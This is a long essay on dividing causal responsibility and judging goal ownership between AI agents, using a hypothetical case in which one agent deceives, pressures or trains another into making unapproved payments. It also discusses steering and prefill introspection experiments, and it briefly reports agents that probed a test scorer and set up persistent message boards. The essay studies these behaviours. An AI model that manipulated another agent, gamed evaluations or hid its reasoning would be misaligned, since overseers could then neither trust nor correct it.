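*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility among agents whose actions have uncertain results. In its example, a westbound and a northbound self-driving car approach a junction in the snow and will crash if neither stops. Braking fails 20% of the time for the westbound car and 60% of the time for the northbound one. If neither brakes, the chance of a crash is 1. It would have been 0.6 if only the northbound car had braked, 0.2 if only the westbound car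 had, and 0.12 if both had. Each car's share is the amount its braking would have reduced the risk, averaged over the cases where the other car brakes and where it doesn't. This gives the westbound car 0.64 and the northbound car 0.24. The total is 0.88 because a risk of 0.12 would have remained even if both had braked. The westbound car gets the larger share because its braking was more likely to work.

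To calculate what one car contributes to a crash, Mu and Najib assume that the other does whatever makes a crash least likely. For the invoice, this would mean comparing A's pressure with the best thing A could have done instead of with silence. Suppose that in case one a reminder from A to wait for the manager would have cut the careless B's chance of paying from 0.51 to 0.11. The difference A makes to the careless B would then be 0.70 instead of 0.30. This is a reasonable way to measure a missed opportunity to prevent harm, but it makes the result depend on a view about how A should have behaved. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

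### What an agent inherits and what it adds

None of these measures separates what B added from what B passed on. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) proposes one that does. Suppose a late train delays a second train, which delays a third. In a but-for test of the second train, we compare the third train's delay with what it would have been if the second had run on time. To find the second train's intrinsic contribution, we compare the third train's delay with what it would have been if the second had added nothing to the delay it inherited.

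Janzing and colleagues also imagine three authors who write a document in turn, each adding a section. The middle author's intrinsic contribution is her own section. But she could also have corrected her predecessor's mistakes, so in another sense she had influence over that section too. They accept both ideas as answers to different questions. If B passes A's false report on to another agent, B adds nothing to the error, although B could have stopped it.

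To calculate intrinsic contributions, a researcher writes each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term, which covers whatever those causes do not determine. The noise terms must be independent. Substituting one equation into the next then expresses the outcome entirely in noise terms. Each variable's intrinsic contribution is how much knowing its noise term reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

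Suppose X is the urgency of A's message, N is what B adds, and Y is how strongly B leans towards paying. X and N vary independently, each with a variance of 1. If

Y = 0.8X + N

then the variance of Y is 0.64 + 1 = 1.64. X contributes 39% and N contributes 61%, whichever the researcher counts first. Now suppose instead that

Y = X · N

where X and N are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Knowing X alone reveals nothing about Y, which is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. Once the researcher also knows N, Y is certain. All the credit therefore goes to whichever variable comes last in the count. Janzing and colleagues average over the orders with the Shapley value, which gives each variable half, but the equation offers no other reason for that division.

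In information theory, information about an outcome is unique if only one source carries it, redundant if each source carries it, and synergistic if it is available only to someone who knows both sources. The product X · N is purely synergistic. Janzing and colleagues compare a closely related case to encryption. Someone without the key cannot detect any connection between a text and its encrypted version, even though the text helped produce it. Redundancy arises when two agents always send B the same message, as copies of one model might.

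An engineer can measure how much A's message reveals about the payment, how much B's disposition reveals, and how much the two reveal together. These three measurements have to determine four unknowns: two unique parts, one redundant part and one synergistic part. They are enough in the extreme cases, but in general the engineer also has to choose a definition of redundancy, and different definitions give different divisions.

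Intrinsic contribution fails to separate B's own will from A's influence when B is a single language model, though it seems suited to the task. B's dispositions are in its weights, which determine the function that turns A's message into a response, so the noise term contains only the randomness of sampling. The measure would then credit B with that randomness and leave out B's carelessness. A researcher can include carelessness by comparing many models with different weights, but if all of them are equally careless, carelessness does not vary and its contribution is zero. Janzing and colleagues accept this kind of result for trains. They regard a large expected delay as a flaw in the timetable, and a large variation in delay as a sign of trouble in running the trains.

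The answer also changes if the model leaves out an earlier cause. Suppose B's carelessness comes entirely from records that A wrote a year before. If the model includes those records, it shows that B inherited all of its carelessness, but if it covers only the day of the payment, the carelessness looks like B's own contribution. Janzing and colleagues expect this, since a reader who did not know about the first author would also credit the second with both sections. So for training data, the result depends on how far back the investigator looked.

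### Which route the harm took

An effect can also be divided by the route it takes. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, consider an AI that suggests treatments for sepsis and a clinician who can override it. Suppose a patient does badly, and a simulation indicates that a different suggestion from the AI would have led to a better result. That could be because the other treatment is better for the patient, or only because suggesting it would have prompted the clinician to step in. To isolate the effect that passes through the clinician, they imagine that the AI's own actions stay the same but the clinician acts as he would have after the other suggestion. The resulting change in the patient's outcome is the clinician-specific effect.

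A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), divides the total effect of a decision into shares. In one simulated case, the treatment failed after the clinician accepted the AI's advice at the tenth step. If he had rejected it and used a different treatment, the patient would have had an 82% chance of recovery. Of this effect, 45.6% came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% from the change in the patient's condition.

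The effect through the agents alone and the effect through the patient's condition alone do not always add up to the total effect. To make the parts add up, Triantafyllou and colleagues measure the contribution of the patient's condition after the agents have adjusted their behaviour, so any interaction between the two counts towards the patient's condition. This is like counting pressure first in case two and giving carelessness 0.70. The percentages also depend on an assumption about how chance works in the simulation, because observed data alone do not determine what would have happened to a particular patient. The same difficulty arose with the two accounts of the 81 payments.

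In the invoice case, A has no access to the money, so its whole effect on the payment passes through B. This is true both of the false report, which changes only B's beliefs, and of pressure that reorders B's aims. Agent-specific effects can therefore show that the harm went through B, but not whether B's will played any part in it.

### When A chooses its message to suit B's weakness

In the calculations so far, A's pressure did not depend on whether B was careless. But A might know that B is careless and choose its messages accordingly. Suppose that, with the chances from case two, A pressures every careless agent and leaves the careful ones alone. The logs would then cover only two of the four conditions, careful agents without pressure and careless agents with it. Careful agents would make the wrongful payment in 1% of cases and careless agents in 81%. An auditor might attribute the whole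 difference to carelessness, although carelessness without pressure adds only 2 percentage points.

An engineer can fill one of the gaps by sending A's messages to a careful B, which pays 11% of the time. But A would not have sent those messages to a careful B. It might have sent a forged approval instead. Suppose that would have worked 60% of the time. B's carelessness then raised the chance of payment by 70 percentage points if we hold A's messages fixed, and by 21 points if we let A adapt. Triantafyllou and colleagues face a similar choice in the sepsis case. When they work out how the clinician would have behaved, they let the AI respond to his new decisions rather than hold its later actions fixed.

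If A applies pressure exactly when B is careless, A's intrinsic contribution is zero, because B's carelessness fully determines A's message and the message adds no variation of its own. The calculation is correct, but using it to assign blame would excuse A completely for exploiting B, only because A did so every time B was careless.

### Causal shares and blame

A court that divides damages between wrongdoers may consider the strength of each one's causal connection to the harm, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as one factor alongside their degrees of fault. Halpern similarly distinguishes degree of responsibility from degree of blame, because blame also depends on what an agent knew or should have known. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient through a side effect he had no way of knowing about may have the highest degree of responsibility but deserve no blame.

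Degrees of responsibility and blame can also differ when everyone has the same information. Halpern imagines ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner and kill him. One has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

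The Shapley values in case two do not depend on what either agent knew or whether it was at fault. A's share would be 0.44 whether A chose its messages to exploit B or wrote the same way to every agent and did not know that B was careless. B's share would be 0.36 whether B was indifferent to approvals or had never learned what they were for.

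## Tests of whether a goal is the second system's own

Causal shares also don't settle whether B's carelessness is its own. An agent owns a goal when its relation to the goal makes acting on it the agent's own doing. On several well-known accounts, ownership depends only on what the agent is like when it acts, regardless of how it came to be that way. These accounts are convenient to apply to language models, because an engineer with B's weights and context can test B without finding out who wrote its training data.

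### Desires, values and reasons

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who both want the drug and take it. The unwilling addict also wants to stay clean, and wants that desire to be the one he acts on, so he has disowned the craving that moves him. The willing addict is happy with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt calls the desire to act on a particular desire a second-order volition. The willing addict's craving is his own because he has a second-order volition in its favour. An agent with no second-order volitions is a "wanton", which acts on its strongest desire and doesn't care which one that is.

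Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about desires is still a desire, so a second-order volition can fail to be the agent's own just as a craving can. Adding a third-order desire raises the same question about that desire. Frankfurt's answer was that a decisive commitment to a desire settles the question at every level, which Watson found arbitrary.

Watson looks instead to what the agent values, meaning what the agent judges worth doing when calm and honest with himself. A squash player who has just lost badly may long to smash his racket into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. If he does it, the desire has moved him against his values. Watson later conceded a difficulty with this account in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987). People sometimes wholeheartedly do something they don't think best, because it is fun or thrilling, and it would be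 odd to deny that they act as they want to.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), focus more on how the process behind an action handles reasons than on what the agent approves of. The agent must be receptive to reasons, recognising them in a pattern that other people can understand and that includes some moral reasons. The agent must also be at least weakly reactive, which means that in at least one possible situation where the same process operates and there is good reason to act differently, the agent would do so for that reason. Alfred Mele's standard counterexample is an agoraphobic who hasn't left his house for years. He would not go next door for his daughter's wedding, but he would run outside if the house were on fire. He reacts to one reason, yet it seems wrong to conclude that he controls his staying in. Fischer and Ravizza also require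 the process to be the agent's own, and they look at the agent's history to decide whether it is.

### Four checks on the payment agent

Each of these three accounts suggests an experiment on B, and a fourth experiment is to rerun B without A's messages. The table gives the expected results for the three invoice cases.

| Check | False report | Pressure | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A's messages | B waits for approval | B waits for approval | B still pays |
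| Examine B's other choices | Checks approvals | Checks unless someone hurries it | Skips checks everywhere |
| Give B a good reason to stop | Stops | Stops if the reason outweighs the hurry | Depends on the kind of carelessness |
| Ask B whether it stands by the payment | Disowns it on learning the truth | Unclear | Unclear |

The easiest check is to remove A's messages, and any notes B saved about them, and see whether the goal remains. In the pressure case, B would no longer make the payment, but it would still tend to give way when hurried, a weakness it had before A wrote to it. The check is a poor test of ownership by itself. A human accountant pursues many goals that she would drop if her manager withdrew a request, and nobody thinks she lacks a will of her own in pursuing them.

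To examine B's other choices, the engineer needs a way to get from many decisions to the preferences behind them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, provide one. They trained models to choose on behalf of invented characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who was buying a washing machine. Each character scored an option *x* with a hidden formula:

U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

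Here xᵢ is one of five attributes, such as noise or price, and pᵢ is how much the character cares about that attribute. The minimum and maximum put every attribute on the same scale. The training data contained the choices but not the numbers pᵢ. The researchers used logistic regression to recover these numbers from the trained model's choices. For every model size they tested, the recovered numbers eventually had a correlation of about 0.9 with the hidden ones.

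An engineer could do the same with a few hundred invoices that vary in size, lateness and approval. If B gives approval a weight near zero regardless of the supplier or the day, its carelessness fits the rest of its conduct. In the pressure case, the engineer would fit the formula once to B's choices on a calm day and once to its choices after A's messages. If the weight on approval fell from 0.9 to 0.2 while the weight on lateness rose from 0.3 to 0.8, the engineer would have directly measured A reordering B's aims.

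The formula captures what moves B, but Watson's account distinguishes what moves an agent from what it values. One way to look for that difference is to have B review how another agent handled an unapproved invoice. If B consistently criticises the other agent for skipping the check and then skips it too, B resembles the squash player more than someone who thinks approvals are a waste of time.

### Telling a good reason from a loud one

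The check on reasons needs a control, because filler text often swayed models in the persuasion experiments as readily as an argument did. Suppose B cancels the payment on 80% of runs after learning that nobody has been on the building site for a month. If it also cancels on 75% of runs after an equally long and firm message about the colour of the invoice, only 5 percentage points of the 80% are a response to the reason.

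Mele's agoraphobic shows why testing B with one very strong reason isn't enough either. The engineer should start with a mild reason, such as that the manager will be free in ten minutes, and work up to a warning that the police are investigating the supplier. If B stops only for the police warning, it has very little control over its habit of paying. The engineer can also ask B whether each fact counts against paying. If B agrees that it does but pays anyway, B is receptive to reasons but not reactive to them. If B doesn't see why a missing approval is relevant, the fault lies in its grasp of reasons.

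In the training case, this check can distinguish two kinds of careless B. One never looks up approvals but stops at once when somebody mentions that there isn't one. The other reads that there is no approval and pays anyway. Their payment records might look identical until someone told them an approval was missing.

The pressure case raises a problem that critics of Fischer and Ravizza have often pointed out: how to decide what counts as the same process. The engineer can delete A's messages before offering a reason if the process is B in general, but has to keep them if the process is B under pressure, and B may then do much worse on the test. The second description seems right, since Fischer and Ravizza want to assess the process that actually led to the action, but their theory has no rule for how finely to describe that process.

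### Why asking the model is not enough

Frankfurt's account makes the last check the most important. To test for a second-order volition, the engineer should ask B about both the payment and its tendency to pay. Better still, the engineer could let B edit its own standing instructions. If B regrets its habit, it should be willing to add a rule that it must always wait for approval, and to keep that rule the next time it delays a payment.

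The influence that led B to make the payment may also have shaped what B says about itself. If A's sample records contained remarks such as "speed matters more than paperwork", B could have learned these remarks along with the habit they defend. The company running B might also have told it to stand by its decisions. Or B might be wrong about why it acts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but usually did not acknowledge this in their written reasoning.

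Atkinson and colleagues measured this gap. In a separate conversation, they asked each trained model to state the numbers pᵢ it would use for a character, which it had not been trained to do. After 1,000 training steps, a model with 32 billion weights made choices that closely followed the hidden preferences (a correlation of 0.82), but the numbers it stated had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its actual choices. By step 3,000, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose just as well but never learned to describe their choices, and two of them ended up giving descriptions that tended to be the opposite of what they did.

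A model can acquire a preference well before it can report having one. If B disowned its carelessness, that might only be because training stopped before B could report it. Even an accurate report could be a coincidence, as when a model calls itself a language model because it learned that sentence. A report is grounded if it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report.

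Atkinson and colleagues looked for grounding inside the models. They scored how much each part of a small trained add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. In models that reported accurately, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In models that reported inaccurately, reporting relied most on layer 38 but choosing relied most on layer 49. Across 32 matched pairs, the overall similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. This is a promising way to check an endorsement without relying on the model's own report, though so far it has been tested only on simple preferences that the researchers had put there.

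### Asking a model whether it meant what it said

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the most relevant experiment on ownership, which tested whether a model uses its earlier internal states when it judges whether an output was intentional. Anthropic first published the results in October 2025, in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

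In this experiment, Lindsey asked a Claude model to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but he wrote a random word, such as "bread", into its answer himself. This technique is called prefilling. He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model usually called it an accident.

Lindsey then added a steering vector for bread to the model's activations on the sentence, before the prefilled word, and asked the question again. He had made this vector, which roughly represents the concept, by recording the model's activations when someone asked it about bread and subtracting its average activations for other words. With the vector added, the model often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason why it had thought of bread.

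Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the concept that matched the prefilled word reduced how often the model called its answer an accident, and reduced it more than adding an unrelated concept did. Adding the matching concept after the prefilled word had no similar effect. The drop was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many older Claude models. The effect appeared only when he added the concept within a certain range of layers, and it peaked slightly past the middle of the model.

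The controls make this good evidence that the model compares its output with something like an earlier intention, but that comparison can easily go wrong. Lindsey had fixed the word "bread" in advance, so the added concept did not cause it. The model still took responsibility for the word because Lindsey had also planted a matching intention. An investigator can learn from this kind of endorsement that an act matches B's internal state, but not that the state produced the act or that the state originated with B.

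Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable. In a related test, he added a concept to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an "injected thought". At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. The ordinary commercial models never falsely claimed to detect one in 100 trials without an added concept. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 answers hinted that it had noticed something. Adding numbers to a model's activations is also unlike anything it encounters in normal use.

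### The experiments of 2026

A later experiment avoids the artificial concepts. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. They found that the model tends to settle on a topic before writing its first word. If the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is", the model could usually tell afterwards that someone had prefilled the opening. As a model reads, it saves intermediate results for every token to refer back to. When the researchers replaced the saved results for the open-ended request with those from a request to describe haggis, the model no longer reported a prefill.

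This worked in all five subject areas tested. The probability of a correct "prefilled" verdict started between 0.56 and 0.99, and fell to 0.16 in one area and below 0.01 in the other four. The reverse change made the model disown answers it had chosen freely, in all eight areas tested. The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to judge whether an answer was its own only when asked, by checking what the saved record contains at that point. An engineer who wants to know what B intended should therefore examine the state B was in when it paid, if anyone saved it, and treat B's later account as separate evidence.

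Other researchers doubt that the "injected thought" results show introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did about as well as chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may notice only that something is odd. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, similarly found that large open models could detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it, and tended to guess common words such as "apple".

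Noticing an injected change may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. A finished base model was right 89.6% of the time at the best setting, but only 37.7% when the change was made a few layers later. A very simple classifier that read the model's activations scored 99.1%. It scored 37.2% on a network with random weights, well above the one-in-nine chance rate. The information is easy to read from the activations, so finding it doesn't require a general ability to inspect one's own workings.

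These criticisms count strongly against the claim that a model can tell where its thoughts come from, which B would need to do to say whether A had influenced it. They apply less well to the test of whether the model meant its answer. A model that noticed only oddness would have no reason to accept "bread" more readily after Lindsey added the concept of bread than after he added something else. More broadly, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have some access to their own tendencies that an outside observer lacks, although success on one task doesn't readily carry over to another.

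Training also affects what a model reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of the open model OLMo. The versions that had only learned to predict text or imitate good answers claimed to detect injected thoughts whether or not there were any. Reports became reliable after the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In another model, Gemma 3, the researchers removed an internal direction associated with refusing requests. The model then detected 63.8% of injected concepts, up from 10.8%, and false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. The injected concepts were the same before and after, so much of the model's earlier failure to report them came from a learned habit of denial. B's answer when asked whether it stands by a payment could reflect a similar habit, whether or not A influenced the answer.

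### Measuring intention from conduct

Researchers can also estimate an agent's intention without asking it anything. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes two measures, agency and intention quotient, for working out afterwards whether an autonomous system meant to cause a harm. An earlier paper by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), defines them like this:

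agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P is the chance of the outcome given how the agent actually behaves. P_max is the chance if the agent did everything it could to bring the outcome about, and P_min is the chance if it did everything it could to prevent it. If P_max is much higher than P_min, the agent could have made a large difference to the outcome. If P is also close to P_max, the agent acted much as it would have if it had wanted the outcome, which is evidence of intention.

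B can always pay and can always refuse, so its agency over the payment is 1. If the careless B pays 81% of unapproved invoices under pressure, its intention quotient is 0.81. If the bank then independently blocks nine in ten of these payments, P_max drops to 0.1 and P to 0.081. The quotient stays at 0.81, but the agency falls to 0.1. B's conduct is the same, but the outcome is much weaker evidence of what B was trying to do.

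In the invoice case, the quotient doesn't distinguish someone who pays an unapproved bill to be punctual from someone who wants to pay unapproved bills, because both do the same thing and score highly for it. Cano Córdoba's analysis also generates alternative scenarios, and a well-chosen one could distinguish the two motives. If B pays an unapproved invoice that isn't due for another month, for example, punctuality is a poor explanation. If B believed A's false report, its quotient for paying an unapproved invoice would be close to 1, so the engineer has to calculate the probabilities from what B had reason to believe.

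In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues test an act's purpose more directly by asking whether the agent would still have acted the same way if the outcome had been guaranteed whatever it did. In the pressure case, the engineer could assure B that the supplier will stay on site whether or not the money arrives today. If B then waits for the manager, keeping the supplier was its reason for paying. The carelessly trained B would probably pay anyway. Both methods are easiest to apply where someone can list the agent's options and calculate or simulate their results, as with a payment or a car at a junction. For an agent that writes open-ended emails, evaluators can only guess at P_max.

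### Weights, character and running instance

All these tests assume that there is one B to examine. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe an influential view that there isn't. A writer called Janus proposed it in 2022, and Murray Shanahan developed it. On this view, a model that has only learned to predict text is a simulator, which can produce any character found in its training data and has no identity of its own. Later training selects one character, the helpful Assistant, but the model has no special attachment to it. Asking which goals are the model's own would then be like asking which of an actor's roles is the sincere one.

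Atkinson and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. A single trained model held separate sets of preferences for 100 characters and applied the set that matched the name in the prompt. Similarly, B may check every approval if its operator tells it to be a cautious bookkeeper, but none if the operator tells it to be a deal-maker who never misses a deadline.

The weights, the character and the running instance all have dispositions, and an engineer can measure each of them by choosing what to hold fixed. To assess the weights, the engineer varies everything else, including the character. To assess a character, the engineer keeps the instructions that define it and varies the messages and tasks. To assess the running instance, which is one particular conversation, the engineer restarts copies of it from just before the payment. B might pay unapproved invoices 3% of the time on average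 across many characters, 40% of the time as the deal-maker, and 81% of the time in the conversation where A is hurrying it. All three figures can be correct, because the first describes the weights, the second the character and the third the running instance.

The Assistant also seems to differ from the other characters a model can play. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured Llama's confidence in the next word as it read text it had written as various characters. Its confidence was higher when it read as the same character that had written the text, and highest when that character was the ordinary Assistant. The effect was much weaker in the version without later training. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 detected injected concepts best as the Assistant, and began to report concepts that hadn't been injected when the prompt turned the exchange into a story about other characters. Both results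 concern confidence and self-report rather than goals, so they don't prove that the Assistant's goals are the model's own. Testing that would require measuring B's concern for approvals under a hundred different characters. If the concern stayed high in nearly all of them, it would be hard to call it just part of a role.

Arbel and colleagues, who approach the problem from law, point out that an AI's goals don't reliably belong to one model, instance or thread of conversation, and that a cluster of agents may share goals or have competing ones. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's action to a human who may have to answer for it, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting unit with coherent goals. Only thick identity matters for whether a goal is a system's own, and the right unit may differ from one goal to the next.

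The agents that attacked Hugging Face had goals at more than one of these levels. Their readiness to set up message boards persisted after the messages were erased, and it probably belonged to the weights. Their interest in how the scorer worked depended on the test they were taking, and the same model with a different job would have had no reason to care about the scorer. KAM1196A's promise to run a risky experiment existed only in its own conversation, so another copy of the model would not have had that commitment.

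## Whether a goal's origin in another agent makes it less its own

Suppose two payment agents have the same weights, but A deliberately made one careless, while the other became careless without anyone intending it. The two would give the same results on every test of their values and intentions. If ownership depends only on what an agent is like when it acts, both own their carelessness equally. Many philosophers think it also matters how the agent came to be that way.

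Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), quote an example from Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things, and has thought for years about why. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires a team to secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now loves long days at work and approves of her values when she reflects on them. By Frankfurt's or Watson's standards, her new devotion to philosophy is her own. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their present psychology is the same in every relevant respect.

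### Pereboom's four cases

The best-known manipulation arguments are about free will. A universe is deterministic if its past and its laws allow only one future. Compatibilists think that people in such a universe could be free and responsible, and incompatibilists disagree. Derk Pereboom argues for incompatibilism with four stories about Professor Plum, who decides to kill White for selfish reasons. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) summarises the stories, and the table pairs each with a similar one about B.

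| Case | Professor Plum | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning selfish just before he decides | A adds a steering vector to B's activations just before it decides |
| 2 | Manipulators program him at the start of his life | A writes the data from which B first learns |
| 3 | A selfish society raises him | B learns from the records of an industry that skips approvals |
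| 4 | He grows up normally in a deterministic universe | B learns from ordinary text that nobody chose with approvals in mind |

Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case, even though he responds to reasons and his decision agrees with his higher-order attitudes. No two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters to responsibility, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation in all four cases is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision. The same explanation would apply to everyone in a deterministic universe, so no one there would be responsible for their decisions.

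In B's case, the step from the first case to the second is the easiest to reject. The vector changes one decision, while B's other choices may still show respect for approvals, and the carelessness disappears when A stops adding the vector. Carelessness learned from A's training data affects all of B's choices. Pereboom could reply by changing the first case so that A adds the vector on every run. But adding the same numbers at the same point every time has the same effect as building them into the model, so A would then have given B a new disposition, much as training does. The other steps are harder to reject because B might end up with the same weights in the second, third and fourth cases. Anyone who wants to excuse B in only one of them has to justify that by a difference in its history.

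### Mele's zygote argument

Mele's version involves no interference with an existing person. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, knows the laws of nature and the state of the world. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she creates a zygote (a fertilised egg) that will grow into a man called Ernie, who will bring the event about. Another man, Bernie, is exactly like Ernie and does the same thing, but his zygote formed in the ordinary way. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

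1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is neither free nor responsible.
2. Nothing relevant to freedom or responsibility separates Ernie from ordinary people in a deterministic universe.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic universe are neither free nor responsible.

Mickelson (2015) objects that the premises support the claim that free will and deterministic laws never occur together, but not the stronger claim incompatibilists want, that the laws are what takes freedom away. Similarly, showing that B never owns a goal when A has trained it would not show that A's part in the training is the reason.

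Patrick Todd thinks the argument also works with a weaker premise. If Diana's plan makes Ernie even slightly less blameworthy, and he doesn't differ from Bernie in any relevant way, then determinism makes everyone less blameworthy. Some compatibilists accept this and remain compatibilists, since people who are less blameworthy are still to blame.

Todd makes another argument in *Manipulation and Moral Standing*. It seems absurd for a manipulator to blame the agent it set up, and he thinks the best explanation is that the agent is not responsible. Matt King replied that if the agent were not responsible, nobody could rightly blame it, so Todd's explanation doesn't show why blame from the manipulator is especially objectionable. If A's developer complained about B's carelessness, which A's records had produced, the complaint would be hypocritical whether or not B was at fault, while the same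 complaint from the client would not be.

Randomness does not seem to make a manipulated agent more responsible. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, a kind woman whose manipulators give her a killer's values. Chance then leaves three possibilities open: she kills one neighbour, kills his twin brother, or falls unconscious. She kills the first neighbour, and it is hard to see why the other two possibilities would make her more responsible. B's sampling also leaves several possibilities open. If the careless B refuses to pay on 19% of runs, that doesn't make its carelessness on the other 81% any more its own.

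### Holding the manipulated agent responsible

Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument. He thinks an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in the fourth case, and so should be undecided about it. If neighbouring cases don't differ in a relevant way, that person should also be undecided about the first case. This is a hard-line reply because McKenna doesn't grant that manipulation excuses Plum. Someone who gives a soft-line reply grants that Plum is excused and looks for a relevant difference between him and ordinary people.

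McKenna defends the hard line by pointing to real people who change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts say they did. Few people would conclude that a new father's devotion to his child isn't really his.

McKenna thinks a manipulated agent can be just as responsible for its later acts as anyone else, but that it is responsible for fewer things, because an ordinary agent can also be responsible for the character it acts from. On this view, the careless payment in the training version of the invoice case would be B's own, but B would not be responsible for having become careless.

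The hard line is much more difficult to accept in another of Mele's examples. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he had mixed feelings about his cruelty, and he freely set out to get rid of them. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists erases her values while she sleeps and gives her Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she finds that it fits her values perfectly, and she kills him that afternoon. The hard line implies that Sally is responsible for the murder, though perhaps less responsible than Chuck is for his.

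Part of the reluctance to blame Sally may come from anger at the psychologists. Mele checks this by making the manipulator blameless too, for example by supposing that Diana is insane. Another way to check is to use a case with no manipulator. In one such case, Natalie is as kind as Sally was until a strange electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values in the night, and she too kills a neighbour. If Natalie deserves an excuse, anger at a manipulator cannot be the reason.

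### When the influence bypasses the agent's judgement

One soft-line explanation covers both Sally and Natalie. People can examine their values and decide whether to keep them. Chuck used this ability to become what he is, but the psychologists bypassed it in Sally and the storm bypassed it in Natalie. On a bypassing view, this is why Sally and Natalie don't own their murderous desires in the way Chuck owns his.

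Influences that bypass a person's reasoning are too common for bypassing to be an excuse by itself. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) discusses Mele's example of Carl, who has resolved not to eat snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator flashes a hidden message that gives Carl a resistible urge to eat one, and he gives in about 5% of the time. His responsibility for eating the snack hardly seems to depend on whether the urge came from the message or arose normally. Those who think bypassing can excuse someone therefore need further conditions, such as how much the influence changed and whether the person could resist it.

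On this view, it matters when A contributed to B's training. If B handled approvals well until a later round of training on A's records made it careless, it would resemble Sally. If A's records were instead part of the text from which B first learned language, B would resemble Ernie, because it had no earlier judgement for A to bypass. John Martin Fischer draws a similar line between Pereboom's cases, as Pereboom reports in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*. Fischer thinks that Plum is not responsible when the scientists intervene directly, but can be responsible when they worked only at the beginning of his life. He explains the difference by requiring that the process behind an action be the agent's own.

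A difficulty with applying the view to B is that training changes B's weights regardless of what B would say about the records if asked to review them. By that standard, the lessons that taught B to respect approvals bypassed its judgement as much as A's lessons did, and even if B were careful, its care would not be its own.

Under a narrower version, the question is whether B would have rejected the lesson before the training. Developers could test this by showing the earlier B a sample of A's records and asking what is wrong with them. If B objects to the missing approvals, and the training then removes that objection, its position is close to Sally's. If it sees nothing wrong, A's records did not override any commitment B had. With subliminal data, even a careful B would find nothing objectionable in a list of numbers, so the developers would also have to tell it what training on them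 would do.

### Agents with engineered values

Hakli and Mäkelä apply Mele's ideas to robots. Other philosophers usually argue that robots lack some capacity that responsibility requires, such as emotion or the ability to reflect on their own desires, and engineers usually reply that they can build it into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä suppose the engineers succeed in building a robot that is conscious, has emotions and adopts the values it thinks best supported by reasons. They argue that its history could still stop it from being responsible, because the way engineers gave it these capacities is more like the dean's treatment of Beth than like growing up.

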